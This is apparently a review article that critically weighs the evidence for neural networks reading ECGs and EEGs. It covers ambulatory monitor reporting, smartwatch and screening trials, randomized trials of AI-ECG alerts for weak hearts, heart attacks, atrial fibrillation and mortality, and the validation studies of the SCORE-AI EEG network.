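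Defenders of the networks reply that the networks are at least consistent, which is an advantage. A cardiologist who reviewed the mistakes in Ribeiro's test found that some of the residents' and students' errors came from inattention, which doesn't affect a network. But a network's learned error can affect more patients than a cardiologist's careless misreading of one ECG, because the network repeats the error on every ECG that shows the same pattern, in every hospital that uses it.

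Consistency on one recording also does not guarantee consistency between machines. Schots and colleagues describe a network, built to detect a weak heart, that performed well on its developers' data but unevenly at other institutions.

Physician confirmation is also less useful when the network and the physician make the same errors. If each misses 10% of cases, together they miss only 1% when their errors are independent, but still 10% when they miss the same cases. Labels from outside the ECG, such as findings from X-ray examination of the coronary arteries, can make the network's errors more independent of the physician's for heart attacks, but not for most rhythm diagnoses.

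### A report without the technician

A two-week heart monitor recording contains about 1.4 million heartbeats, too many for a physician to read. Usually a technician reviews the recording with the help of a program, corrects the program's labels and selects episodes for a report to the physician. In *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (2025), Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues tested whether a network called DeepRhythmAI could do the technician's work.

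The proposal removes the technician, but a physician would still confirm the episodes that the network selected. No one would look at the rest of the recording. The network would therefore give decision support when it found an episode, but its negative readings would be autonomous.

The study used recordings from 14,606 American patients who had worn a monitor for an average of 14 days between 2016 and 2019. At the time, 167 certified technicians read the recordings as part of their ordinary work, with the help of an older program. Johnson's group ran the network on the same signals and selected 5,235 short strips, mostly ones on which the network, the technicians or both had marked an abnormal rhythm. Panels of three readers, including at least two board-certified cardiologists, then labeled the strips without knowing what the network or the technicians had reported.

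The main result concerned five critical arrhythmias. An arrhythmia counted as missed only if the reader detected none of its episodes in the recording. In the table, complete heart block means that no impulses pass from the atria to the ventricles.

| Arrhythmia | Sensitivity, network | Sensitivity, technicians | PPV, network | PPV, technicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, 30 seconds or more | 99.1% | 90.5% | 82.3% | 88.9% |
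| Other fast atrial rhythms, 30 seconds or more | 97.3% | 62.9% | 70.6% | 65.8% |
| Ventricular tachycardia, 10 seconds or more | 98.0% | 64.4% | 27.2% | 67.7% |
| Pause of 3.5 seconds or more | 100% | 80.6% | 65.7% | 91.2% |
| Complete heart block | 96.4% | 52.6% | 51.2% | 76.3% |
| All five | 98.6% | 80.3% | 71.3% | 82.7% |

The network missed a critical arrhythmia in 3.2 of every 1,000 patients, while the technicians missed one in 44.3 of every 1,000. Technicians were about 8 times as likely as the network to miss a diagnosis in recordings of one or two days, and about 18 times as likely in recordings of eight days or more. Johnson and colleagues suggest that fatigue and too much information contributed to the technicians' errors, but their older software probably did as well.

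The network raised 12 false alarms per 1,000 days of recording, or about one for every 6 recordings. The technicians raised 5 per 1,000 days, or about one for every 14 recordings. For 1,000 patients, the network would produce roughly 95 more false alarms and 41 fewer missed diagnoses than the technicians.

That is a good exchange if physicians recognize the false alarms, but they may not always do so. Almost three in four of the network's reports of ventricular tachycardia were wrong, and this diagnosis can lead to an implanted defibrillator. In Bogun's hospital study, physicians failed to correct 24% of false computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation. At that rate, the 95 extra false alarms would lead to about 23 wrong diagnoses, which would offset part of the gain.

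Johnson's group considers the network safe to use without technicians, partly because 99.9% of its negative readings were correct. They compare this with a 99% benchmark for a blood test used to rule out serious heart problems. But the technicians, who missed about one critical arrhythmia in five, also met that benchmark, at 99.1%, because most patients had no such arrhythmia.

The sensitivities in the table are probably too high for both the network and the technicians, since the study could not count arrhythmias that both missed. This doesn't undermine the network's lead. A more practical limitation is that the study covered only one network and one type of monitor. Medicalgorithmics makes both and employed some of the authors, although the steering group met without the company's employees.

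The study also did not test technicians using the new network. If technicians reviewed only the episodes it flagged, they could remove many of the false alarms before the report reached a physician. This would preserve most of the gain in sensitivity and still save much of the labor.

Johnson and colleagues measured accuracy, not patient outcomes. The patients had received care based on the technicians' reports years before the network read their recordings. Neither this study nor the earlier accuracy studies randomly assigned patients to have their ECGs read with or without human review.

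Such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose 10 in 1,000 patients died or had a stroke within a year under the usual arrangement, and one in 20 of the 41 additional diagnoses prevented such an event, or about 2 per 1,000 patients. The trial would then need about 35,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that counted wrong treatments and delayed diagnoses could be much smaller.

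### Watches and the people they do not notify

A smartwatch gives its reading to the wearer without review by a technician or physician. The optical sensor in early Apple Watches measured pulse timing. It could detect an irregular rhythm but could not show whether P waves were missing, so the wearer needed an ECG to confirm atrial fibrillation.

About 2,200 of the 419,297 participants in the Apple Heart Study received a notification. The investigators offered them an ECG patch to wear at home, but only 450, about a fifth, returned one that could be analyzed. Of those patches, 34% showed atrial fibrillation. People who felt unwell may have been more likely to return the patch, in which case the rate among everyone notified would be lower.

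The study says almost nothing about missed cases, because participants without a notification did not get a patch. If the 34% applied to everyone notified, the watch found about 750 people with atrial fibrillation. How good that is depends on the other 417,000:

| Undiagnosed atrial fibrillation among people not notified | People missed | Share of all cases found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 417 | 64% |
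| 1% | 4,170 | 15% |

The study's results fit both rows, so a wearer cannot take the absence of a notification as evidence of a normal rhythm. To measure sensitivity, the investigators would have had to give patches to a random sample of the people who were not notified. The study also had no comparison group without watches, so it could not show whether the notifications prevented strokes.

### Finding more atrial fibrillation and preventing strokes

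The randomized trials of screening have been less encouraging than the accuracy studies. In LOOP, a Danish trial that Svendsen and colleagues published in 2021, about 6,000 people aged 70 to 90 with at least one other risk factor for stroke received either an implanted heart monitor or usual care. Over roughly five years, doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 31.8% of the monitored group and 12.2% of the usual-care group, and people in the monitored group were more than twice as likely to start an anticoagulant.

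Strokes and other blockages from blood clots occurred in 4.5% of the monitored group and 5.6% of the others. Major bleeding was slightly more common with monitoring, at 4.3% against 3.5%. Both differences could have been due to chance. The LOOP results are therefore compatible with a modest benefit, but detecting nearly three times as much atrial fibrillation clearly did not prevent strokes in proportion.

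One likely reason is that a continuous monitor finds brief episodes that carry less risk than the atrial fibrillation that doctors find on an ordinary ECG. Johnson and colleagues cite newer evidence that some people with brief episodes may still benefit from anticoagulants. STROKESTOP, a Swedish trial also published in 2021, gave a slightly more favorable result. It invited people aged 75 or 76 to record short ECGs at home for two weeks. After about seven years, 31.9% of those invited had died or had a stroke, another clot or serious bleeding, compared with 33.0% of those not invited.

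*Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)* describes a later British trial that used a patch monitor and a neural network from iRhythm. The network produced preliminary findings, iRhythm's technicians reviewed them, and the investigators received a report but did not reread the ECGs. Patients' own doctors could order more tests but didn't have to. The trial thus kept the technicians' review and dropped the physician's confirmation, the reverse of what Johnson's group proposes.

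Wijesurendra and colleagues published the results in 2025. Among 5,040 older people at increased risk of stroke, 6.8% of those offered the patch had been diagnosed with atrial fibrillation after two and a half years, compared with 5.4% of those not offered it. Strokes occurred in 2.7% of the group offered the patch and 2.5% of the other group.

A perfect reading of the patch would hardly have changed this. The difference in diagnoses was about 36 people. Even if treatment had prevented a stroke in one of every 20 of them, the group would have had only about two fewer strokes out of almost 70.

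### False alerts from implanted monitors

An implanted monitor like those in LOOP can send alerts for years, and someone at the clinic has to review them. According to a press release from Implicity (2026), a 2026 comparison of several manufacturers' monitors in *JACC: Clinical Electrophysiology* found that they still produced many false alerts despite AI and other improvements. Implicity sells remote monitoring software and has an interest in this finding, since the release also announces US clearance of its own program for filtering such alerts.

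The company says its filter removes up to 76% of the false alerts that remain after the manufacturers' own filtering. That figure is the best result, and the studies the company cites for it appeared as abstracts in journal supplements. In the release, the company says that sensitivity remains high but does not report how many genuine alerts the filter removes by mistake.

That number matters most for safety, because the filter's negative readings are autonomous. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 alerts, 700 of them false. A filter that removes 76% of the false alerts and keeps 98% of the genuine ones would leave 462 to review, saving more than half the work. It would also discard six genuine alerts, and the clinic would learn of them only if someone checked a sample of the discarded alerts.

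## Randomised trials of AI-ECG alerts sent to physicians, 2021–2026

The screening trials of heart monitors found more atrial fibrillation without clearly preventing strokes. AI-ECG alerts, in which a neural network reads a patient's ECG and warns the physician about a possible condition, may likewise detect more disease without improving patients' health. Since 2021, researchers have published randomised trials of such alerts for weak hearts, heart attacks, atrial fibrillation and the risk of death. In each trial, physicians remained responsible for the patients in both groups.

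### Alerts for a weak heart

The ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. A low ejection fraction is treatable but may cause no symptoms at first. Doctors measure it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, which costs too much to give to everyone who has an ECG. A neural network that picks out likely cases from the ECG could help doctors decide whom to scan.

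*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (Xiaoxi Yao and colleagues, 2021) reports EAGLE, a trial of AI-ECG alerts in American primary care. The investigators randomised 120 care teams from 45 clinics or hospitals, rather than individual patients. The teams' 22,641 patients had no history of heart failure and had an ECG as part of ordinary care. A neural network read every ECG for signs of low ejection fraction, but only the 181 clinicians in the intervention teams received the results.

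When the AI-ECG result was positive, the clinician got an email suggesting an echocardiogram and decided whether to order one. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that clinicians who neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for declining got more emails.

When a trial assigns whole teams, a clinician who learns from the alerts to examine ECGs more closely can't apply that lesson to patients in the comparison group. But patients of the same team tend to receive similar care, so each one adds less information. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, a meta-analysis, treats EAGLE's 22,641 patients as equivalent to 12,216 independent ones.

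Within 90 days, clinicians newly diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or lower in 2.1% of patients in the alert group and 1.6% in the control group (P = 0.007), a difference of about five diagnoses per 1,000 patients. The network flagged about 60 of every 1,000 patients. Among those 60, the alerts led to roughly seven more echocardiograms and three more diagnoses. The other two additional diagnoses were in patients about whom clinicians received no email, so chance may have contributed to the overall difference.

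Patients in hospital already receive more tests, which could leave fewer cases to detect through an alert. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a similar network on 13,631 inpatients under the care of non-cardiologists at a teaching hospital in Taipei. They assigned each patient to a group by medical record number, and physicians saw an on-screen warning when a patient in the alert group was at high risk. Within 30 days, physicians newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 1.5% of the alert group and 1.1% of the other group.

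The two trials reached their results in different ways. The table covers only the patients whom the network flagged. The Taipei percentages come from the trial's patient counts, and the last line for EAGLE assumes that every diagnosis came from an echocardiogram.

| Flagged patients | EAGLE, no alert | EAGLE, alert | Taipei, no alert | Taipei, alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had an echocardiogram | 38.1% | 49.6% | 42.5% | 36.7% |
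| Received a new diagnosis | 14.5% | 19.5% | 8.6% | 12.6% |
| Echocardiograms that found a low ejection fraction | 38% | 39% | 20% | 34% |

The EAGLE result is easy to explain because clinicians scanned more of the flagged patients, and the additional scans led to a diagnosis about as often as the others. In the Taipei trial, clinicians scanned fewer flagged patients but found more cases. Flagged patients in the alert group saw a cardiologist more often (29.3% against 23.5%), and Tsai and colleagues suggest that cardiologists were better at choosing whom to scan.

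This can't be the whole explanation, because the yield also rose among flagged patients who saw no cardiologist. Their physicians scanned 30.3% of them instead of 40.4%, yet the share of scans that found a low ejection fraction rose from 18% to 32%. All of these patients had the same high-risk warning, so physicians could not have used the warning alone to decide whom not to scan. They may have examined the patients more carefully, or part of the difference may be chance. Tsai's group added the analysis of consultations after seeing the data and asks readers to treat it with caution.

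The Taipei trial has a more serious problem. The investigators originally registered a trial of 84,000 patients at several hospitals, with a main outcome of an ejection fraction of 35% or lower within 90 days. They then raised the cutoff to 50%, shortened the period to 30 days and limited the trial to one hospital. They say they made these changes early on, but they updated the registration only in October 2024, more than a year after enrolment ended.

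Eighteen patients in each group received a new diagnosis of an ejection fraction of 30% or lower. All of the additional diagnoses were of ejection fractions from 31% to 50%, so the original endpoint might have shown a much smaller difference.

The meta-analysis combined EAGLE, the Taipei trial and a third trial from Nigeria, and found 36% more new diagnoses with the network (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%). These alerts probably help physicians find weak hearts. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a 2026 review, notes that neither EAGLE nor the Taipei trial was designed to show whether patients then live longer or stay out of hospital. In Taipei, 4.3% of the alert group and 4.5% of the control group died within 30 days. This is no real difference, but a month is very short for heart failure treatment to have an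 effect.

*Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* later estimated that EAGLE's alerts cost $27,858 for each additional year of life in full health. Those additional years come from a mathematical model of patients' lifetimes, not from the trial's measurements, so the figure depends on how much early diagnosis helps patients. A further trial, described in Mayo Clinic's *A Multicenter Pragmatic Implementation Study Of ECG-AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Software*, will also count diagnoses, this time of an ejection fraction of 40% or lower.

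### Screening in pregnancy

Some women develop a weak heart late in pregnancy or in the months after birth. Doctors can easily miss it because normal pregnancy causes similar symptoms. Nigeria has the highest reported rate in the world, about one case in 96 deliveries. *Artificial intelligence guided screening for cardiomyopathies in an obstetric population* (Adedinsewo, Morales-Lara and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 1,232 women at six Nigerian teaching hospitals, randomly assigned to AI screening or usual care. The women were pregnant or had given birth within the past year, and 1,195 completed the first visit.

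The screening group had two AI tests. One network read a standard 12-lead ECG and usually returned its result within a week. The other used a digital stethoscope that records heart sounds and a single-lead ECG, and gave staff the result immediately. Women in the comparison group also had a 12-lead ECG, but the network reported only an estimate of their age and sex.

Using the stethoscope, the investigators found a low ejection fraction in 24 of 587 women (4.1%), significantly more than the 12 of 608 (2.0%) found under usual care. Using the network that reads 12-lead ECGs, the kind most hospitals record, they found 20 (3.4%), which was not a statistically significant difference from usual care (P = 0.125).

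Reviews have blurred this distinction. Lin and colleagues list the 4.1% under AI-ECG. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues, 2025) counts it among the benefits of ECG-based AI. Schots and colleagues report that the trial found no significant difference.

The design also favored the networks. Every woman in the screening group had an echocardiogram at the first visit, and the investigators counted a case if the AI test was positive and the scan confirmed it. In the comparison group, a woman had a scan only if her doctor ordered one, and some may have gone without one because of the cost. The trial therefore compared AI screening plus a guaranteed scan with usual care. Doctors acting on their ordinary suspicion might also have found more cases if their patients had been guaranteed a scan.

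The stethoscope raised many false alarms, as only 22 of the 122 women it flagged at the first visit had a low ejection fraction. It missed just one case, so it could still be useful where cardiologists are scarce, as in Nigeria, which has about 450 for more than 200 million people.

Twelve women in the screening group died, compared with three in the other group (P = 0.026), so the trial is poor evidence that screening saved lives. Screening is unlikely to have caused the difference, since most of the additional deaths were from kidney failure, infections or unknown causes. Adedinsewo and colleagues suggest that staff may have heard about more of the deaths in the group they saw more often. Nigeria has no national death registry, and the investigators learned of nine of the 15 deaths by telephone.

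A follow-up study, *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients*, tested two commercial neural networks that read 12-lead ECGs on 1,820 women in four countries. The better network distinguished weak hearts from normal ones well in every region, although its sensitivity varied between hospitals. These results support the accuracy of the 12-lead test but do not show that using it changes care.

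### Alerts for heart attacks

ARISE, a Taiwanese trial published in 2024, tested alerts for ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), a type of heart attack that physicians already agree how to treat. A neural network read the ECGs of emergency patients and inpatients. In the intervention group, it notified the cardiologist on duty when it detected STEMI, and the cardiologist decided whether to open the artery. Only 145 of the 43,234 patients in the trial had STEMI.

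The main result was the door-to-balloon time, from arrival at the hospital to the opening of the artery. Lin and colleagues report a median of 82 minutes for the 67 emergency patients with the alert and 96 minutes for the 65 without it (P = 0.002).

The alert probably worked because cardiologists had good reason to trust it. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that doctors override 49% to 96% of clinical alerts. In ARISE, 89.5% of the network's heart attack alerts were correct, compared with 12.9% for the conventional program in the hospital's ECG machines. Cardiologists would soon stop responding to alerts that were wrong as often as the conventional program's.

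The comparison of door-to-balloon times may be biased because it includes only patients whose heart attack was recognised. If the network found difficult cases that doctors in the other group missed, those cases counted towards the average in only one group. Randomisation covered all 43,234 patients, so it does not guarantee that the 67 and 65 patients compared here were alike. These two groups were nearly the same size, which suggests that any such bias was small.

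ARISE was far too small to show whether the alert saved lives. If the alert lowered mortality among heart attack patients from 8% to 7.2%, a trial would need about 17,000 heart attacks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ARISE's rate of 145 heart attacks among 43,234 patients, the trial would have to enrol about 10 million people.

Queen of Hearts, a network that received regulatory authorization in 2026, looks for a blocked artery even when the ST segment isn't clearly raised. Lin and colleagues cite a comparison by Herman's group in which the network had a sensitivity of 80.6% and a specificity of 93.7%. Applied to 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a blocked artery, the results of that comparison would be:

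| Reading | Blocked arteries found, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual ST-segment criteria | 33 | 21 |
| Expert cardiologists | 73 | 39 |
| Network | 81 | 57 |

Queen of Hearts, a neural network, finds 48 more blocked arteries than the usual criteria and raises 36 more false alarms. That trade-off looks good, though these figures measure only accuracy. The prospective studies in Lin and colleagues' 2025 review include no randomised trial of the network.

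ARISE is no substitute for a randomised trial of Queen of Hearts, because its alert mostly sped up treatment for patients who would have received it anyway. Queen of Hearts alerts would send some patients to the catheter laboratory who would have to wait under the usual criteria. They could do more good than the ARISE alerts, but also more harm, since a false alarm can lead to an invasive procedure. A randomised trial would have to count both the arteries opened sooner and the procedures that found no blockage, and preferably deaths and heart failure too.

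### Alerts for atrial fibrillation

Lin and colleagues also list a trial with 520 emergency patients and inpatients whose ECGs a network had classified as positive for atrial fibrillation. Non-cardiologists were treating all of them, and the physicians of 275 received an alert. Within 90 days, 47.8% of the patients in the alert group had a new diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, compared with 36.0% of the others. In the alert group, 23.3% started a modern anticoagulant, compared with 12.0% of the others, or about one more patient for every nine alerts.

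This is a large change in prescribing. The trial's main endpoints were prescriptions, diagnoses, scans and referrals, so it can't show whether the harm from strokes that the additional treatment prevented was greater than the harm from bleeding that it caused. More than half of the patients in the alert group received no new diagnosis. Some of those patients' alerts may have been wrong, and physicians may have ignored others that were right.

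PULsE-AI, an English trial of a related approach, used health records instead of ECGs to predict who might have undiagnosed atrial fibrillation, and invited high-risk patients for testing. Hadida Barzilai and colleagues report that doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation or a related rhythm in 5.63% of high-risk patients in the intervention group and 4.93% in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.486).

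The same review gives a more favorable figure of 9.41%, but this covers only the people who came for testing. People who accept an invitation may differ from those who don't, so comparing them with the whole control group loses the benefit of randomization. The trial shows that a prediction can easily fail to change care when the patient has to take the next step.

### An alert for the risk of death

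Only one of these trials made death its main endpoint. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) tested a network that uses an ECG to estimate a patient's risk of death. In *When medical AI is lifesaving*, the cardiologist Eric Topol found at the time that none of the 88 earlier randomized trials of medical AI had aimed mainly to reduce deaths.

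The trial took place at two hospitals in Taiwan and included 39 attending physicians and 15,965 of their emergency patients and inpatients. The investigators randomly assigned the patients, so the same physician could have patients in both groups. For patients in the alert group, physicians could read the AI report and received a warning message if the risk was high, but the warning did not order a test or treatment.

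Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group and 4.3% of the control group had died. The absolute difference and the number of patients per death avoided are:

4.3% − 3.6% = 0.7 percentage points

1 ÷ 0.007 ≈ 143 patients

The alert group had 8,001 patients, so this comes to about 56 fewer deaths, but the estimate is very uncertain. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' death rates over the 90 days, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). With a control mortality of 4.3%, that interval ranges from one death avoided for every 78 patients to one for every 2,300. A few more deaths in the alert group would have made the result statistically insignificant. A later cost analysis that Lin and colleagues cite is just as uncertain. It estimates a cost of $59,500 per death avoided, with an interval from a small saving to $385,950.

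The network sent a warning when a patient's score exceeded that of 95% of a reference population. Hospital patients are sicker than that population, so about 10% of them, roughly 800 in each group, crossed the threshold. Among these patients the hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). If all 56 avoided deaths were among them, physicians avoided one death for every 14 patients flagged.

The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) treats this concentration of benefit in an "algorithm-defined" subgroup as a limitation, but it seems more like a strength of the trial. The investigators planned the analysis in advance, the network defined the subgroup the same way in both trial arms, and only flagged patients triggered a warning. A large benefit among patients without a warning would have been much harder to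 believe.

It is less clear how the alert could have prevented so many deaths, and the investigators concede that they don't fully know. The published abstract reports that flagged patients in the alert group received more intensive care. This could plausibly have prevented deaths, because a physician who gets a warning may reexamine the patient, order tests or move the patient to a unit where nurses notice deterioration within minutes.

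The causes of death make the result harder to explain. Among flagged patients, 0.2% of the alert group and 2.4% of the control group died of heart disease, which is one or two deaths against about 19 in groups of about 800. The alert would have had to prevent more than 90% of cardiac deaths to produce this difference, and no treatment for a mixed group of hospital patients is likely to do that. With so few deaths, the confidence interval is wide, from a 44% to a 99% reduction.

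Even taken at face value, cardiac deaths account for only about 17 of the 56, so the rest must have had other causes. In the control group, a high score also predicted death from cancer and from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Closer attention could well save a patient with sepsis, where treatment within hours matters, but it would rarely prevent a death from advanced cancer within 90 days.

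For comparison, implanted defibrillators lowered mortality by about 28% over 20 months in MADIT-II. The populations are too different for a direct comparison, but a 31% reduction within 90 days would be remarkable for a simple warning message, and it should be tested in a second trial before hospitals rely on it.

Another possible explanation is that the alerts drew care away from the control group. Intensive care beds and physicians' time are limited, and the same 39 physicians treated both groups. If a warning moved a flagged patient ahead of an equally sick control patient, part of the difference between the groups would come from delayed care for control patients. A hospital that used the alert for everyone would then see a smaller benefit. Randomising whole hospitals or wards would avoid this problem but require many more patients.

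### Who ran the trials and what they counted

Two groups of developers, in Taipei and at the Mayo Clinic, ran five of the six alert trials. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that Mayo developed the EAGLE network and licensed it to a new company, Anumana. The National Defense Medical Center in Taipei licensed its algorithm to the computer manufacturer Quanta, and 13 of the mortality trial's authors may profit from its use outside Taiwan's military hospitals. Hadida Barzilai and colleagues also list financial interests for the Nigerian trial, but none for ARISE.

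The results may still be right, but developers are likely to get better results from their own software than others would. They know how to connect it to the hospital's records and can persuade colleagues to take the alerts seriously. They also test it on patients and ECG machines similar to those in its training data. Lin and colleagues report that a Taiwanese network for detecting an ejection fraction of 35% or lower had a sensitivity of 92.6% at the hospital where its developers built it and 63.6% elsewhere.

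The mortality network may also perform worse at other hospitals. Lin and colleagues report that a network from the same group had an area under the curve of 0.89 for death within one year at its home hospital, but 0.69 for death within five years in a Brazilian dataset. Some of the drop is because predicting further ahead is harder, but an American or European hospital could not assume that the same threshold would identify the right patients.

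None of the trials could blind physicians in the alert group to the alerts, because the alerts were meant to influence them. This matters little for deaths, because a physician's expectations don't change whether a patient is alive after 90 days. Those expectations can affect a diagnosis, however. If a patient's ejection fraction is hard to measure and lies somewhere between 48% and 53%, a cardiologist who has seen an alert may be more inclined to report 49%, which creates a new case. This was probably not the main reason for the Taipei result, because the clearest increase in new cases was at ejection fractions between 31% and 40%, well below the cutoff.

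The choice of endpoint is the larger limitation. If some weak hearts have gone undiagnosed, an alert that persuades doctors to scan the right patients will almost inevitably produce more diagnoses, whether or not the patients benefit. Taj and colleagues similarly conclude that AI alerts across internal medicine reliably improve processes of care, but that the evidence that they help patients is still limited.

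### A physician in both groups

All of these trials compare physicians who have some help from a neural network with physicians who do not. The difference between the groups measures the value of adding the alert, which depends partly on how the alert reaches the physician. ARISE, for example, would probably have saved less time if the alert had gone to an inbox that nobody checked at night.

None of the trials had a group in which the machine's reading led to treatment without a physician's decision, so they can't show whether the physician's judgment improved the result or made it worse. In EAGLE, clinicians left about half of the flagged patients without an echocardiogram despite the emails. They may have known that those patients would not benefit from the scan, or they may have missed treatable disease. Investigators could test this by comparing the EAGLE alert with a system that automatically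 orders an echocardiogram for every flagged patient.

The trials also show the risk of relying on a negative reading. In EAGLE's control group, between 40% and 50% of the new diagnoses were in patients whom the network had not flagged. In Taipei, 21 of 71 (30%) were. Physicians found these patients because they still ordered echocardiograms for their usual reasons, such as a murmur or breathlessness. A clinic that scanned only flagged patients would have avoided most of its echocardiograms but missed these diagnoses.

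## Expert-level automated EEG reading and its effect on patients, 2018–2026

Earlier spike detectors marked single waves and left the rest of the EEG to a human reader. SCORE-AI, a neural network from the Norwegian company Holberg EEG, is designed to read the whole EEG. It classifies routine EEGs as normal or abnormal and sorts the abnormal ones into four categories. Tveit, Aurlien and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Automated Interpretation of Clinical Electroencephalograms Using Artificial Intelligence* that it performed at the level of human experts.

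The developers trained the network on 30,493 EEGs. The recordings came from a single center and lasted 31 minutes on average, according to The Hospitalist. Seventeen experts had reported the EEGs using the SCORE vocabulary, so each recording already had a list of findings. The network also uses the patient's age and sex, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Improving the Management of People With Epilepsy*, a 2026 review.

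| What the network looks for | Example | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | | 0.95 |
| Generalized epileptiform | Spikes over both sides of the head at once | 0.96 |
| Focal epileptiform | Spikes from one area | 0.91 |
| Diffuse nonepileptiform | Slow waves across the head of an awake adult | 0.93 |
| Focal nonepileptiform | Slow waves over one area | 0.89 |

The area under the curve is also the chance that the network scores a random recording with the abnormality higher than a random one without it. An area of 0.89 means that the network ranks 11 of every 100 such pairs in the wrong order.

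Tveit's group tested SCORE-AI on 100 EEGs read by 11 experts, and on 9,785 EEGs from one center, read by 14 experts. Expert opinion was the reference standard for both sets. The Hospitalist reports that SCORE-AI sometimes agreed with individual experts more than they agreed with one another. This is unsurprising, because a network trained on many readers' reports learns what the readers have in common, including their shared mistakes.

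### Sixty recordings with a known diagnosis

One further test used a better reference standard, because doctors diagnosed patients from a recorded attack rather than from the sharp waves between attacks. For *Accurate identification of EEG recordings with interictal epileptiform discharges*, Kural, Jing and colleagues (2022) had collected 20-minute EEGs from 60 patients whose typical attacks had been captured on video and EEG together. Thirty had epilepsy, and the others had attacks that can resemble it, such as fainting, sleep disorders and psychogenic seizures, which have a psychological cause.

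The test was deliberately hard because all 30 patients without epilepsy had sharp but harmless waves on their EEGs. Three experts read the recordings and decided by majority. Kural's group also ran three older detectors on the recordings, and Tveit's group later did the same with SCORE-AI.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 93.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% |
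| SCORE-AI | 86.7% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Encevis | 96.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| SpikeNet | 66.7% | 63.3% | 65.0% |
| Persyst | 100% | 3.3% | 51.7% |

Persyst flagged 29 of the 30 patients without epilepsy. The older detectors did so badly partly because a single marked wave made the whole recording positive. A 20-minute recording contains 600 two-second segments. A detector that wrongly marks one segment in 600 is right 99.8% of the time, but if its errors fall at random, it will leave only about 37% of healthy recordings unmarked. SCORE-AI classifies the recording as a whole, so its errors don't add up across segments.

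Kural's group set every detector's threshold in advance, because adjusting it afterward to fit the 60 recordings would have overstated the detectors' performance. A stricter threshold would have raised Persyst's specificity but lowered its sensitivity.

The comparison between SCORE-AI and the experts is much closer. The network classified 53 recordings correctly and the experts 50. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy is 79.2% to 94.9% for the network and 71.5% to 91.7% for the experts, so the network could be considerably better or somewhat worse than the experts. Specificity is even less certain because it was measured in only 30 patients. A result of 27 out of 30 is compatible with a true specificity of about 73% to 98%.

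*Rewiring the brain*, a 2026 review, nevertheless calls the network's specificity significantly higher than the experts'. The network correctly cleared 27 patients and the experts 22. Even if the network was right about all 22 of those and five more, an exact test for paired readings gives

P = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

which is above the usual limit of 0.05. To estimate an accuracy of 88% to within three percentage points either way, a study would need about 450 patients, all with a diagnosis from a recorded attack or equally good evidence. Few hospitals can collect that many.

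The 86.7% sensitivity applies only to recordings that contain discharges, because Kural's group included patients with epilepsy only if their 20 minutes contained them. A first routine EEG finds discharges in 29% to 55% of people with epilepsy, so the network would detect only about 25% to 48% of the people who have the disease. Its specificity would probably be higher in everyday work, where many healthy patients have no misleading sharp waves.

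### Tests on other patients

Neural networks that read ECGs have sometimes done much worse on another hospital's machines. Mansilla, Tveit and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability of electroencephalographic interpretation using artificial intelligence*, tested SCORE-AI for the same weakness by running the unchanged network on EEGs from 104 patients in a different part of the world, recorded with different equipment. Half of the EEGs were normal, and the rest were divided equally among the four categories. Overall accuracy was 92% for the network and 94% for three experts.

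This result is encouraging but less precise than it looks. The published confidence interval for the network is 90% to 94%, but 104 yes-or-no answers would give about 85% to 97%. The narrower interval fits about 520 answers, or five per patient, so the researchers probably counted one answer for "abnormal" and one for each category. If they did, a program that called every recording normal would score 80%, because the correct answer to most of these questions is no.

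Mansilla's group also examined whether the network made more errors on recordings with normal variants, which are harmless patterns that can resemble disease. Among 52 recordings, presumably the normal half, the network misclassified 4 of the 14 with normal variants and 3 of the 38 without them. The group concluded that the network performed well regardless of normal variants, since the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.07).

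With only 14 such recordings, the test could easily have missed a real difference, and an error rate of 29% compared with 8% is concerning.

According to the study's registration, ISRCTN's *Evaluation of SCORE-AI for EEG classification versus the human expert*, the investigators funded the work themselves. However, the team, Mansilla and colleagues, included two employees of Holberg EEG, which had also paid for the infrastructure of the original study. A test independent of the company would be more convincing.

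Other developers have tried to reduce false detections. *Expert-Level Detection of Epilepsy Markers in EEG on Short and Long Timescales* describes SpikeNet2, a successor to one of the detectors in Kural's comparison. Its developers drew on 17,812 EEGs and used "hard-negative mining", in which they collected harmless waves that an earlier version of the network had marked as spikes, added them to the training set with the correct label, and trained the network again. Some of the recordings came from the SCORE-AI data, so agreement between SpikeNet2 and SCORE-AI would not be fully independent evidence that both are right.

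*Rewiring the brain* cites a far higher accuracy, 99.9% to 100% on two benchmark collections, for a network that distinguished seizures from the activity between them in controlled data. That task is much easier than reading a routine EEG from a patient who may or may not have epilepsy.

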